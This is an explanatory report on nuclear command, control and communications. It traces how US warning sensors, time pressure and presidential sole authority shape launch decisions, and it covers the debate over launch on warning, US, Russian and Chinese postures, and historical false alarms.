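# Automated Systems, Time Pressure and the Decision to Use Nuclear Force

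## How a nuclear launch order is given

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, procedures and communication links through which a state detects a nuclear attack, decides how to respond and sends the order to its forces. Nine states possess nuclear weapons, and far more is public about the US system than about any other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) estimates that the US system has about 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space. Its designers planned mainly for a massive Soviet missile attack with little or no notice, in which perhaps half an hour would pass between the first launch and the first explosions. Since the 1950s, strategists and officials have argued over how much a government should leave to judgement during that half hour and how much it should settle beforehand through rules, authority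 delegated to subordinates or automated systems.

### The weapons and their flight times

The United States has three kinds of long-range delivery system: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos across the Midwest, submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), and bombers that carry cruise missiles and gravity bombs. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one from a submarine close to the American coast might take half that. Bombers take hours. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the system, reconstructed the American response to a Russian attack in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). In his reconstruction, bombers from US bases begin to release their weapons eight to twelve hours after the first Russian launch.

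Nobody can recall or disarm an ICBM or SLBM in flight, as Knight-Boyle (2025) notes in *All the King's Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists study of launch authority. A bomber crew can turn back at any point before it releases its weapons, so a government that doubts its warning can send bombers into the air and still bring them home.

Strategists call a nuclear attack on an opponent who has not yet used nuclear weapons a first strike, and retaliation by the forces that survive it a second strike. An attacker who wants to limit the retaliation must aim at the opponent's weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's 2020 handbook, defines such counterforce targeting as planning to destroy an enemy's military capabilities. It lists bomber bases, submarine bases, missile silos and command centres as typical targets. Countervalue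 targeting aims at the industries, resources and institutions that sustain a war effort.

A silo is a poor place to keep a weapon that must survive a counterforce attack. It cannot move, the attacker has long known its coordinates, and an attacking missile with several warheads can threaten several silos at once. A submarine at sea is hidden and moving, so the attacker has nowhere to aim. (In port it is as exposed as a silo.) The handbook gives a formula that shows how much this matters. Planners calculate the probability that a weapon arrives on its target as

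probability of arrival = weapon reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability of penetrating defences

where prelaunch survivability is the chance that the weapon outlasts an enemy strike. Take, with invented figures, a missile that works nine times in ten and meets no defences. On a submarine at sea, where survival is close to certain, its probability of arrival is about 0.9. In a silo that has one chance in ten of surviving the attack, it falls to 0.09. If the president fires the silo missile before the enemy warheads land, survivability returns to nearly one and the product to 0.9. Most of the pressure to fire early comes from that middle term.

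The same arithmetic affects crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a severe crisis. Vulnerable missiles weaken it because their owner has a reason to use them before losing them, and the opponent, knowing this, has a reason to attack sooner. Submarines reduce this pressure because a president who is sure of a second strike can wait. An American president does not have to launch on warning, that is, before the first warhead lands. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that current policy also allows the country to absorb the attack and respond afterwards.

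### From the satellite to the launch crew

If an adversary fires ICBMs at the United States, infrared sensors on satellites automatically detect the heat of the rocket engines while they burn. According to Blair, this is the first four to seven minutes of flight. The satellites send their data to ground stations, which process it and pass it to three command centres: NORAD in Colorado, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

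Operators and software must then distinguish a launch from everything that looks like one. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 STRATCOM document, which may since have been superseded, that divides this work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out an event from known satellites and from noise such as aurora and solar glare, and discrimination means working out whether its direction and origin make it a threat. Software and operators share all three tasks. According to the instruction, users can lower the rate of anomalous reports but never to zero, and doing so somewhat reduces their ability to detect events.

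People play a larger part in assessment. Automated displays show the event, and staff hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check that the report is valid. The Department of Defense describes the resulting assessment as a combination of sensor information and the judgement of NORAD's commander. According to Blair, the early-warning teams must rate their confidence that missiles threaten North America as none, medium or high, and they report a medium or high rating up the chain of command. They also apply the rule of dual phenomenology, under which two sensors that work on different physical principles, in practice infrared satellites and ground radars, should report the same attack. The radars have a range of about 3,000 miles and cannot detect the missiles until they are well into their flight, by which time the president may already be on the phone.

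Accounts differ on how the president is first contacted. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, and Greg Weaver, a former planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle that under a formal procedure, officers consult progressively more senior people until the Pentagon command centre contacts the White House Military Office, which finds the president and connects a secure channel. In a sudden mass attack, officers would skip the intermediate steps. Blair thought that the first contact might be a direct call from STRATCOM's commander, even to a mobile phone. In both accounts, the president then holds an emergency conference by voice or video with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other advisers, if they can be reached in time. Blair adds that some of them fail to join, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join only listen unless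 the president asks for their views.

STRATCOM's commander describes the threat, the possible responses and their consequences. Most of the responses come from a book of plans that the staff prepared long before. A military aide who travels with the president carries the book in a briefcase, the "football". If the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the duty officer at the Pentagon opens a separate, more formal meeting called the nuclear decision conference. Meanwhile, computers update their predictions of where the warheads will fall. The president can pick a plan, ask for a new one if time allows, or do nothing until the missiles arrive. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose.

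The president must next prove their identity by reading out a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". A machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates a new code every day. The card only establishes who is speaking, although many people believe it holds codes that fire the missiles. Officers at the Pentagon then turn the decision into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that they could send it within a minute.

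Two-person crews in underground launch centres receive the message, open a safe and compare the message's authentication codes with those on a sealed card. If the codes match, they type the number of the plan into a computer, which assigns the targets. They unlock the missiles and, at the set time, turn their keys together, which counts as one vote. Five crews oversee a squadron of 50 missiles, and a launch requires only two votes, so the missiles would still launch if the six officers in the other three crews refused. On a submarine, the launch reportedly needs four people, including the captain. Silo missiles could launch about two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about fifteen.

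In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalled being on duty in Montana with his crewmate one midnight during the Cold War when they received an emergency message from the Pentagon to get ready to fire. They took the keys and codes from the safe and strapped themselves into their chairs. Crews practise all this, and STRATCOM measures how well they do it. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction that requires the services to estimate the probability that a crew will receive a valid message and complete every action within the time limit. The instruction also grades the radio link between airborne command posts and the silos, with 99 per cent connectivity rated satisfactory and anything below 96 unacceptable. Hayes objects that none of this enters the calculation of a weapon's probability of arrival, which assumes a valid and properly issued order. The objection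 seems right about the formula, which describes what happens to a weapon once somebody has decided to use it and does not cover whether that decision rested on a real attack.

### Sole authority

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the chain of communication for a launch but not in the chain of command.

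The president's authority over nuclear use grew out of circumstances rather than a theory of who decides best. In July 1945, the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff approved the directive to bomb Hiroshima, and Knight-Boyle finds little sign that President Truman had any part in issuing it. She thinks his exclusion is a likely reason he took control of further use that August. A National Security Council paper put the principle in writing in 1948, and the Department of Defense restated it in 2024. John F. Kennedy said in 1962 that "history had given him this power" and that there was no logical reason for the president to hold it.

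Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. The opportunity to raise such doubts depends on who starts the conversation. The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from those in which the president wakes the military. In the second case, no missiles are on their way, and the staff can ask questions and call in advisers. The need for speed therefore supports the president's sole authority only in the first case, though that authority covers both. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* acknowledges that the procedure, on paper, leaves enough time to launch the forces under attack, but objects that such speed and concentrated authority may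 let a president rush commanders into carrying out an order.

As far as outsiders can tell, other states divide the decision differently. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Russia, like the United States, as running a large Cold War system under a single decision-maker. Russia's defence minister and chief of the general staff reportedly have briefcases like the president's, but it is unclear from public sources whether the president needs their consent. In China, the authority appears to lie with the top leadership of the Communist Party, which commands the forces through its Central Military Commission. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first. The British prime minister alone can authorise a launch, and because all British nuclear weapons are on submarines, Britain has no silos that it could lose by waiting. India's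 Nuclear Command Authority consists of a Political Council under the prime minister and an Executive Council that supports it.

### Machines in the warning system since the 1950s

Warning was the first part of this sequence to be automated. In 1957 the United States and Canada completed the Distant Early Warning Line, 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle that watched for Soviet bombers. At about the same time, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) began to link the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts the SAGE network among the first computer networks. Also in 1957, the Soviet Union developed an ICBM, which the Arctic stations could not detect. In response, the Air Force built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) in the early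 1960s, with large radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain. All three places still have warning radars, and California and Massachusetts now have them too.

In the 1970s, the Defense Support Program (DSP) gave the United States a second way to detect launches, using infrared satellites. The Space-Based Infrared System has been replacing those satellites since 2011, and its successor, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, is in development. The officers who assess an attack have depended on computer analysis of sensor data for more than sixty years.

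American policy reserves the decision to launch nuclear weapons for a person. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing that decision. But the missile's flight time still limits how long that person has to decide, and they will know little about the attack beyond what the sensors and their operators have reported in the preceding minutes. If there is too little time to deliberate, it is unclear who or what makes the decision.

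## Launching before the warheads land

A government warned of a missile attack can launch on warning, firing on sensor evidence before the first warhead lands, or it can ride out the attack, absorbing the first strike and then retaliating with what survives. Officials and analysts also speak of "launch under attack", but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

In the stricter sense, launch under attack means holding fire until nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's own territory. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, a collection of declassified US documents, describes this as a common way to distinguish it from launch on warning, because the explosions prove that the alarm was not a glitch in the warning system. A president might wait for that proof and still launch many of the country's silo missiles, because the attacker's submarine missiles could hit bomber bases while its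 ICBMs were still on their way to the silos.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff used the term differently. Their dictionary defined launch under attack as a launch after tactical warning (sensor evidence that an attack is already under way) and "prior to first impact", which is the same as launch on warning. The National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research group, describes another usage in its enlarged edition of Burr's collection. Blair reported that at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the term meant that senior commanders with delegated authority would wait for confirmation of an attack but not for evidence of massive destruction.

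Writers still use "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" inconsistently. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, written at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes that the American posture is technically launch under attack and distinct from launch on warning, but calls it launch on warning for simplicity. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, published in War on the Rocks, treats the two terms as interchangeable. It disputes that the United States has a launch-under-attack posture, citing a State Department fact sheet that denies a "launch on warning doctrine". If launch under attack requires more confirmation than launch on warning, a government can truthfully deny having a launch-on-warning doctrine while still planning to launch under attack.

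### Having the option and depending on it

Being able to launch on warning, planning to do so and depending on it are separate steps, and a state can stop at any of them. The ability requires sensors that report an attack early, missiles that can launch within minutes and a command system that connects the two. The United States acquired the missiles first. The earliest ICBMs burned liquid fuel and took up to 15 minutes to launch, but the solid-fuelled Minuteman could launch in seconds. In October 1962, the Secretary of the Air Force told President Kennedy that all twenty missiles in the first Minuteman complex could launch in thirty seconds once they were on normal alert. The BMEWS radars added what Burr calls a rudimentary capability to launch on warning, and the infrared satellites of the early 1970s made it more robust.

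Missile crews were training to launch on warning before some senior officials knew that it was possible. Blair recalled practising it a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974. Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, said in 1970 that launching on warning was "always contrary to US strategic policy". In May 1971, Harold Brown, a former Secretary of the Air Force, wrote that the country could fairly easily develop the capability by the mid-1970s. Burr thinks Brown did not know that it was already part of the American posture.

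The first full plan was a launch-under-attack option added on 1 October 1979 to the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American nuclear war plan. It committed only Minuteman missiles at first, but planners expanded it during the 1980s to include bombers and submarine missiles.

A state depends on launch on warning if its retaliation would fail unless its leaders fired before the incoming warheads landed. Depending on it is much more dangerous than just being able to do it, because leaders who doubt a warning cannot wait without risking their ability to retaliate. A state with enough missiles at sea can keep the option to launch on warning for decades and never depend on it.

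### Counting the minutes

Whether the option is real depends on a subtraction:

time to assess and decide = warning time − time needed to carry out the order

The BMEWS radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of an ICBM attack, and satellites gave nearly 30. Estimates of the time needed to carry out an order varied much more. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, whose study the National Security Archive summarises, found that launch crews needed 11 minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and execute a launch command. They allowed another four minutes to decode messages and transmit the command, for a total of 15. The 11 minutes surprised them. Crews had once needed only six, but Air Force doctrine had set a longer interval so that no crew would try to launch before all the others had finished their preparations.

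Blair thought the analysts were mistaken. He said launching a Minuteman took at most three minutes and suggested that the 11-minute figure was an outdated standard from the late 1960s. In a 1975 report, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the Air Force, estimated that missiles would reach high altitude, a later point than launch, about seven minutes after the president's decision.

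| Estimate of the time needed to carry out the order | Minutes left with 15 minutes' warning | Minutes left with 30 minutes' warning |
|---|---|---|
| McDonnell Douglas: 15 minutes | 0 | 15 |
| RAND: 7 minutes, to high altitude | 8 | 23 |
| Blair: 3 minutes at most | 12 | 27 |

Blair's figure looks the most generous partly because it may leave out the four minutes for decoding and transmission. If those are added to his three, the total is seven, the same as RAND's. The figures in the right-hand column are also slightly too high, because satellites gave a little less than 30 minutes of warning.

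The president gets only part of the remaining time, because officers must first assess the warning, find the president and explain the options. At a meeting of a government advisory committee in January 1971, Commander James Martin estimated that a president would have "about 20 minutes" to decide on launch on warning, which fits the satellite figures if everything else goes quickly. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of less than ten minutes, which is more plausible once the time for the assessment and the telephone calls is subtracted.

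Radar warning alone might leave the president no time to decide. In 1961, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara assured a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess the warning, convene the president and his advisers, send the order, and launch all the alert bombers, all the Atlas E missiles and a third of the Atlas Ds. Burr doubts that this was feasible, because crews could launch an Atlas quickly only if it was already fuelled and on alert. If a missile needed the full 15 minutes to launch, the president would have to give the order as soon as the radar warning arrived.

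Submarine-launched missiles make the problem worse. In mid-1981, defence officials in the Reagan administration examined whether the command system could carry out a launch under attack when American forces were already on high alert. They assumed that attacks on command and communication systems would begin 3.5 minutes after the first Soviet missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. The officials judged the chance of assured execution "extremely low" and thought the prospects poor in a surprise attack as well.

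The attacker largely decides how much time the president will have. If an attack begins with ICBMs from Soviet territory, the president has enough time to launch on warning. If it begins with submarines firing at the command system, there may not be enough time, even though the argument for launching early is that it guards against the worst attack an enemy could make.

### The case for an early launch and its critics

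Launch on warning appealed to planners because they disliked the alternatives. A pre-emptive strike required strategic warning, or intelligence that an attack was being prepared, and nobody could count on getting it. In 1963, a secret study estimated that Soviet retaliation would kill 30 million Americans, and Kennedy concluded that pre-emption was "not possible for us". According to Burr, many military planners found it wholly unacceptable to base strategy on riding out an attack. In 1959, the MIT scientist Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower that infrared sensors could give the country time to fire its missiles before the enemy destroyed them.

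The case that developed from this idea rests on four claims: an attack could destroy the silos, their loss would matter, the warning is good enough to act on, and an enemy who fears an early launch is less likely to attack. The argument that a president should fire on warning depends on the first three. The fourth can be a reason, almost by itself, to keep the option, even for people who hope no president ever uses it.

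By 1971, American officials agreed that the Soviet Union had the means to threaten Minuteman missiles in their silos, mainly by putting several independently aimed warheads on its large SS-9 missile. The Defense Department expected the threat by the mid-1970s, while intelligence analysts expected none until later in the decade at the earliest. In 1968, Strategic Air Command planners had worried about a "pindown" attack, in which submarine-launched missiles would explode above the silo fields to keep the American missiles from launching. The planners considered firing on warning the best military answer but "politically unacceptable". In the archive's view, this was probably because it would reduce the president's control.

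McNamara preferred to make the force harder to destroy. A witness recalled him furiously telling an Air Force general that under him and Kennedy the United States "would never launch on warning", even if that required 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The story is a later recollection, and in 1961 McNamara had described what amounted to a launch-on-warning capability without objecting to it. But in 1962 he refused to deploy the first infrared warning satellites, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important, and he still opposed launch on warning long after he left office. The RAND analysts of 1975, led by Carl Builder, thought fears of a disarming attack were exaggerated, although they saw no good way to protect the silos. A pindown attack could also defeat launch on warning, because the explosions would hit the missiles as they left their silos.

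**Would losing the silos matter?** Nitze, who took the Soviet threat to the silos very seriously, saw three ways to deal with it: acquire a first-strike capability, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and "move entirely to sea". He thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but feared that the country might "be forced" into it. His third option shows the weakness in this part of the case, because losing the silos does not disarm the country if submarines can retaliate. Builder's group concluded that the ICBMs' survival was not important enough to justify "such an awesome commitment".

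Supporters could reply that the silo missiles were meant to hit "time-urgent" targets. In 1964, the Air Force listed 600 of these, chiefly Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, and wanted an average of 1.67 Minutemen for each because some missiles would fail. But a launch on warning comes after the enemy has fired, when some of those missile sites may be empty. William Odom, an Army officer on President Carter's national security staff, raised this objection in autumn 1979 when he read the new launch-under-attack option. Its targets were "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military targets, and he thought it could provoke a major Soviet response. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first attack would also destroy many of the second's warheads, an effect planners call fratricide.

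Odom's criticism applies more to the plan as written than to the idea. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence analyst who examined launch on warning in January 1971, had suggested firing 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles at valuable military targets away from cities, and Brown had proposed targeting bomber bases. Carter's own targeting review had recommended a broad set of military and command targets, with as few civilian deaths as possible. The archive doubts that this would have saved many lives, because so many Soviet military sites were near towns. The planners could have chosen better targets, but that would not have given a president more time or certainty.

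Perez expected "unambiguous warning" from the systems then coming into service. Satellites and long-range radars would detect a mass launch, and a new type of radar would establish with "absolute certainty" how large the attack was and where it was heading. He added that he was not advocating the posture. The archive considers him too optimistic about how quickly the radars could supply usable information.

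In 1960, a National Security Council planning board doubted that upcoming radars would give warning reliable enough to justify launching missiles, which cannot be called back. Gerard Smith, who then directed the State Department's policy planning, also doubted the wisdom of "instant reaction." Ten years later, as head of the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, he asked his Soviet counterparts whether governments should fire "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals" from warning systems. He called such a posture very dangerous.

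Odom wrote that American tactical warning was "just not good enough" to establish that the ICBMs were the target. Even if sensors correctly detected incoming missiles, officers might not know where they would land. If the missiles were not heading for the silos, the main reason to hurry would disappear.

Fred Iklé, who directed the US arms control agency, told the National Security Council in December 1975 that launch on warning was "accident prone" and dangerous. Henry Kissinger replied that command arrangements could ensure that no missile left without presidential authority. Such arrangements guard against an unauthorized launch, but they do not prevent a president from giving a valid launch order in response to a convincing false warning. In June 1980, seven months after NORAD received its most famous false warning of a Soviet attack, Iklé made his case publicly in a *Washington Post*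 article called "The Growing Risk of War by Accident".

**Does the possibility of an early launch deter an attack?** Deterrence is the strongest part of the case for early launch. Soviet missiles sent to destroy the Minuteman force would fly for about half an hour in full view of American satellites. If the president fired in that time, the Soviet warheads would hit empty silos and the Minutemen would be on their way to the Soviet Union. A reasonable chance of this was enough to make the attack, in Brown's words, "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition for a Soviet planner.

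Changing the timing of the attack would not have solved the Soviet planner's problem either. The advisory committee discussed this in January 1971, with Brown present. If the Soviet Union launched its submarine missiles and ICBMs together, the submarine missiles would land first, and the silos would still be intact when the president learned of the explosions. If it timed all the missiles to land at once, it would have to launch the ICBMs first, and the president would have warning while they flew. In either case, a Soviet leader would have to risk his country on the assumption that the United States would not launch its missiles before the silos were hit.

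Brown conceded that launch on warning was not a "sure tactic", and he wanted the capability without necessarily adopting a doctrine of using it. Without a commitment to fire, the president can wait, but the other side still has to plan for a launch. Builder's group reached a similar position, recommending the technical means so that no enemy "would dare assume" that the missiles would still be in their silos. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised several administrations on science, discussed launch under attack in *International Security* in the winter of 1979–80 as a way to strengthen deterrence and a possible remedy for Minuteman's vulnerability. This argument is attractive because the capability can deter an attack without being used and requires no new missile.

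The ability to launch before the warheads landed could deter the Soviet Union only if Moscow believed it existed, and in 1975 American officials were unsure how openly to declare it. Builder's group advised against announcing a policy, because the public would see it as dangerous. The Air Force wanted to launch a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite signal, to "add credibility" to official statements, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense cancelled the demonstration. Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials preferred to leave Moscow uncertain. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, thought it "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational to the Soviets in this regard".

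A frightened opponent, however, may also prepare to fire sooner. K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on Kissinger's staff, warned in 1971 that the capability might push one side into acting rashly in a crisis. Gerard Smith accepted that Soviet uncertainty about American policy had some deterrent value and might help in negotiations, but he thought the risk of Moscow misunderstanding that policy was greater. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States, had already told a member of Kissinger's staff in 1969 that there was little to worry about, since each side would launch all its silo-based missiles as soon as it had warning of an attack.

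Brown was defending having the option to fire on warning, while most of the critics were objecting to its use. Someone could accept his whole argument and still think that a president should almost never fire on warning. But the option deters only if it would work, so crews have to practise it, planners have to prepare targets, and staff have to be ready to offer it to the president within minutes. These preparations make the option easier to choose in a real emergency.

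### Carter's option and Reagan's directive

The Carter administration tried to use the option of launching under attack as a deterrent without depending on it. In June 1978, Pentagon analysts reported that a credible launch-under-attack capability might strengthen deterrence by making Soviet leaders very uncertain about a first strike, but they rejected it as a substitute for modernising the ICBM force. They accepted that a president could make the decision to retaliate in minutes, but thought that American policy should not require it of him. The president and every possible successor would also need to understand the warning systems thoroughly, and if communications with the president failed, authority would have to pass very quickly to an equally prepared successor.

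As Secretary of Defense, Brown ordered work to begin on a launch-under-attack option. The recommendation he adopted described the option as an interim measure that could not replace efforts to make the missiles less vulnerable. Odom urged his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to have it withdrawn, though his memorandum probably went no further. Under Presidential Directive 59, which Carter signed in 1980, launch on warning was not American policy, but planners had to prepare options for it.

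President Reagan replaced that directive with National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13), which made it policy not "to rely on" launching on warning in an "irrevocable manner". But NSDD-13 also required the United States to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how it would respond to a warning, and to be ready to launch its bombers as soon as it received warning of a Soviet nuclear attack.

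The word "irrevocable" makes these instructions compatible, since a president can call back bombers but not missiles. According to the National Security Archive, the directive apparently ruled out launching ICBMs on warning, but not the launch-under-attack option already in the war plan. The Joint Chiefs defined that option as a launch before the first impact, so it is hard to see how the two differ in practice. Perhaps Reagan refused to let American retaliation depend on an early launch but kept that option available.

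This policy was coherent as a way to deter the Soviet Union, but it gave a president in a crisis little guidance, because "not relying" on an option does not forbid its use. Officials had also just found the command system too slow to carry out the option under a submarine attack. In response, the administration pressed for better command and communications, since NSDD-13 did not by itself fix the problem. Later presidents kept the quick-reaction posture, although George W. Bush and Barack Obama had both criticised it. The National Security Archive suggests that they may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

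### American, Russian and Chinese postures now

The United States can still launch on warning. Cheng (December 2025) gives two official reasons for keeping this option. It helps the force survive, and it avoids the destabilising step of putting missiles back on alert during a crisis. Her source for the American posture is a 2015 State Department document, so the evidence is about ten years older than her paper. The government has published little since. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (2026), the National Defense Strategy of January 2026 largely avoids details of nuclear policy.

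Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told a STRATCOM symposium in 2026 that the administration was reviewing its guidance on nuclear employment and would not conduct a new nuclear posture review. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026) reports that he also said the United States requires secure second-strike forces. The newspaper adds that American missile submarines prevent any enemy from being confident that a first strike would destroy the country's nuclear forces. If that is right, the United States does not depend on launching its silo missiles early, although Colby's reported remarks leave open whether a president would do so.

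Recent exercises show that the missiles are ready, but they do not show when a president would fire them. In September 2026, Air Force and Navy crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana tested the Minuteman system up to the signal that ignites the first stage, without launching a missile. Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (2026) reports that the commands came from an aircraft, which serves as the backup if the underground launch centres are damaged or cannot respond. That backup would be useful in an early launch, but it would be needed most after an attack had hit.

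Russian policy is harder to establish. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet planners considered pre-emption, launch on warning and retaliation after an attack, but at first their warning systems were too poor for a quick launch. The Soviet Union later hardened some missiles, such as the SS-18, to launch after nuclear weapons had exploded around them, which is launch under attack in the strict sense. According to Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces, a missile that had withstood a strike could launch in two and a half to three minutes, including a 90-second wait after the strike and 60 seconds for the launch itself.

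Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the warning systems improved. Podvig maintained in 2019 that the Soviet Union did not have such a posture. The National Security Archive points to remarks by President Putin in October 2018 that strongly suggest Russia planned to strike back on warning. These remarks are better evidence than guesses based on missile design, but they are eight years old and do not show how much confirmation a Russian president would want.

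China has changed the most. It traditionally held that a force able to survive a first strike does not need early warning, and for decades it kept warheads apart from missiles. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China is now probably moving towards "early warning counterstrike", which the department compares to launch on warning. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of its launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably confirm the alert. In December 2024, Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as a counterstrike from silos would require.

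If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the alert comes after four, 26 minutes remain. Hans Kristensen, a nuclear forces specialist cited by Cheng, thinks the posture would allow only a couple of minutes for deliberation. Both figures can be right, because radars must confirm the alert, officers must reach the leaders, and the missiles need time to launch. An attack from a nearby submarine would leave less time overall.

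The Defense Department also believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled missiles that are very likely meant for this role. These missiles may not all carry warheads, since the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that China had only about 24 warheads mounted on missiles. *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) concludes that China has all three elements of a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture, including systems that can detect and track an incoming strike. Having the ability does not show that China has adopted the posture. China has not officially acknowledged doing so, and Cheng calls it only "likely".

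Chinese military writings support her view, though unevenly. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, describes a rapid nuclear counterattack after China has confirmed that enemy missiles are on their way but before they explode. The 2020 edition drops that passage and stresses high alert and fast launch after an order. Cheng thinks the change was meant to keep China ready without committing it to fire before the first explosion. The change could also reflect growing caution about the idea, and the omission alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

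The posture is hard to reconcile with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The 2013 textbook treats the two as compatible, since the enemy would already have launched. Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said that launch on warning would violate the promise, and he called on all nuclear states to abandon the practice. China would be responding to a nuclear attack if the warning were true, but would have started a nuclear war if it were false. Its leaders would not know which they had done until it was too late to recall their missiles.

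## False alarms and what a warning proves

A leader who is prepared to fire on warning must first decide whether to believe it. In the United States, officers assess sensor reports every day, and nearly all the reports turn out to be harmless. After two false alarms within a week in June 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated how this process worked. They described three levels of conference call in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). In a missile display conference, duty officers at the main command posts examined ambiguous data. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and began measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had convened one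 by then.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The number of routine conferences rose from about four a day to about twelve. Most were held because a satellite had picked up heat from something other than a missile, or because staff had moved or adjusted a sensor, not because equipment had malfunctioned. Computer and communications faults also caused false indications. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that there were two or three of these a year, but NORAD had kept no record of them before June 1980.

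Odom, the officer on Carter's staff who criticised the launch-under-attack option, was on the list for threat assessment calls. On 21 June 1978 he took part in one that lasted seven minutes, until NORAD found a computer error at the PARCS radar site. Odom told Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item* (1978) that it was the third such call that year. An attack had been very unlikely from the start, because PARCS was one of the last sensors that would detect an incoming missile, and the earlier ones had reported nothing. The evidence for the years after 1980 is thinner. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued but had not led to alert measures.

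### Moonrise, sunlight and real rockets

The first well-known false alarm came in October 1960, when the new BMEWS radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon and the system reported a missile attack. Officers quickly understood that the report was false. The radar had detected a real object, but its designers had not prepared the system to discard echoes from the moon.

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, two days after the launch-under-attack option entered the war plan, the Pentagon telephoned Odom. One of three West Coast radars indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officer should technically have added Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the call. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the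 track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it "very chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He added that staff could have put the president on the line at once, but the president would have had only the same uncertain data.

Hart and Goldwater attributed this alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. But two days after the event, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation made a falling Soviet object look less probable, and that the radar's software should have recognised one. Later work may have settled the matter, or the senators may have repeated the first explanation offered.

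In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training. Odom (1980) noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that such launches were not unusual, but that the "fan" of places where one of the missiles might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers therefore convened a threat assessment conference.

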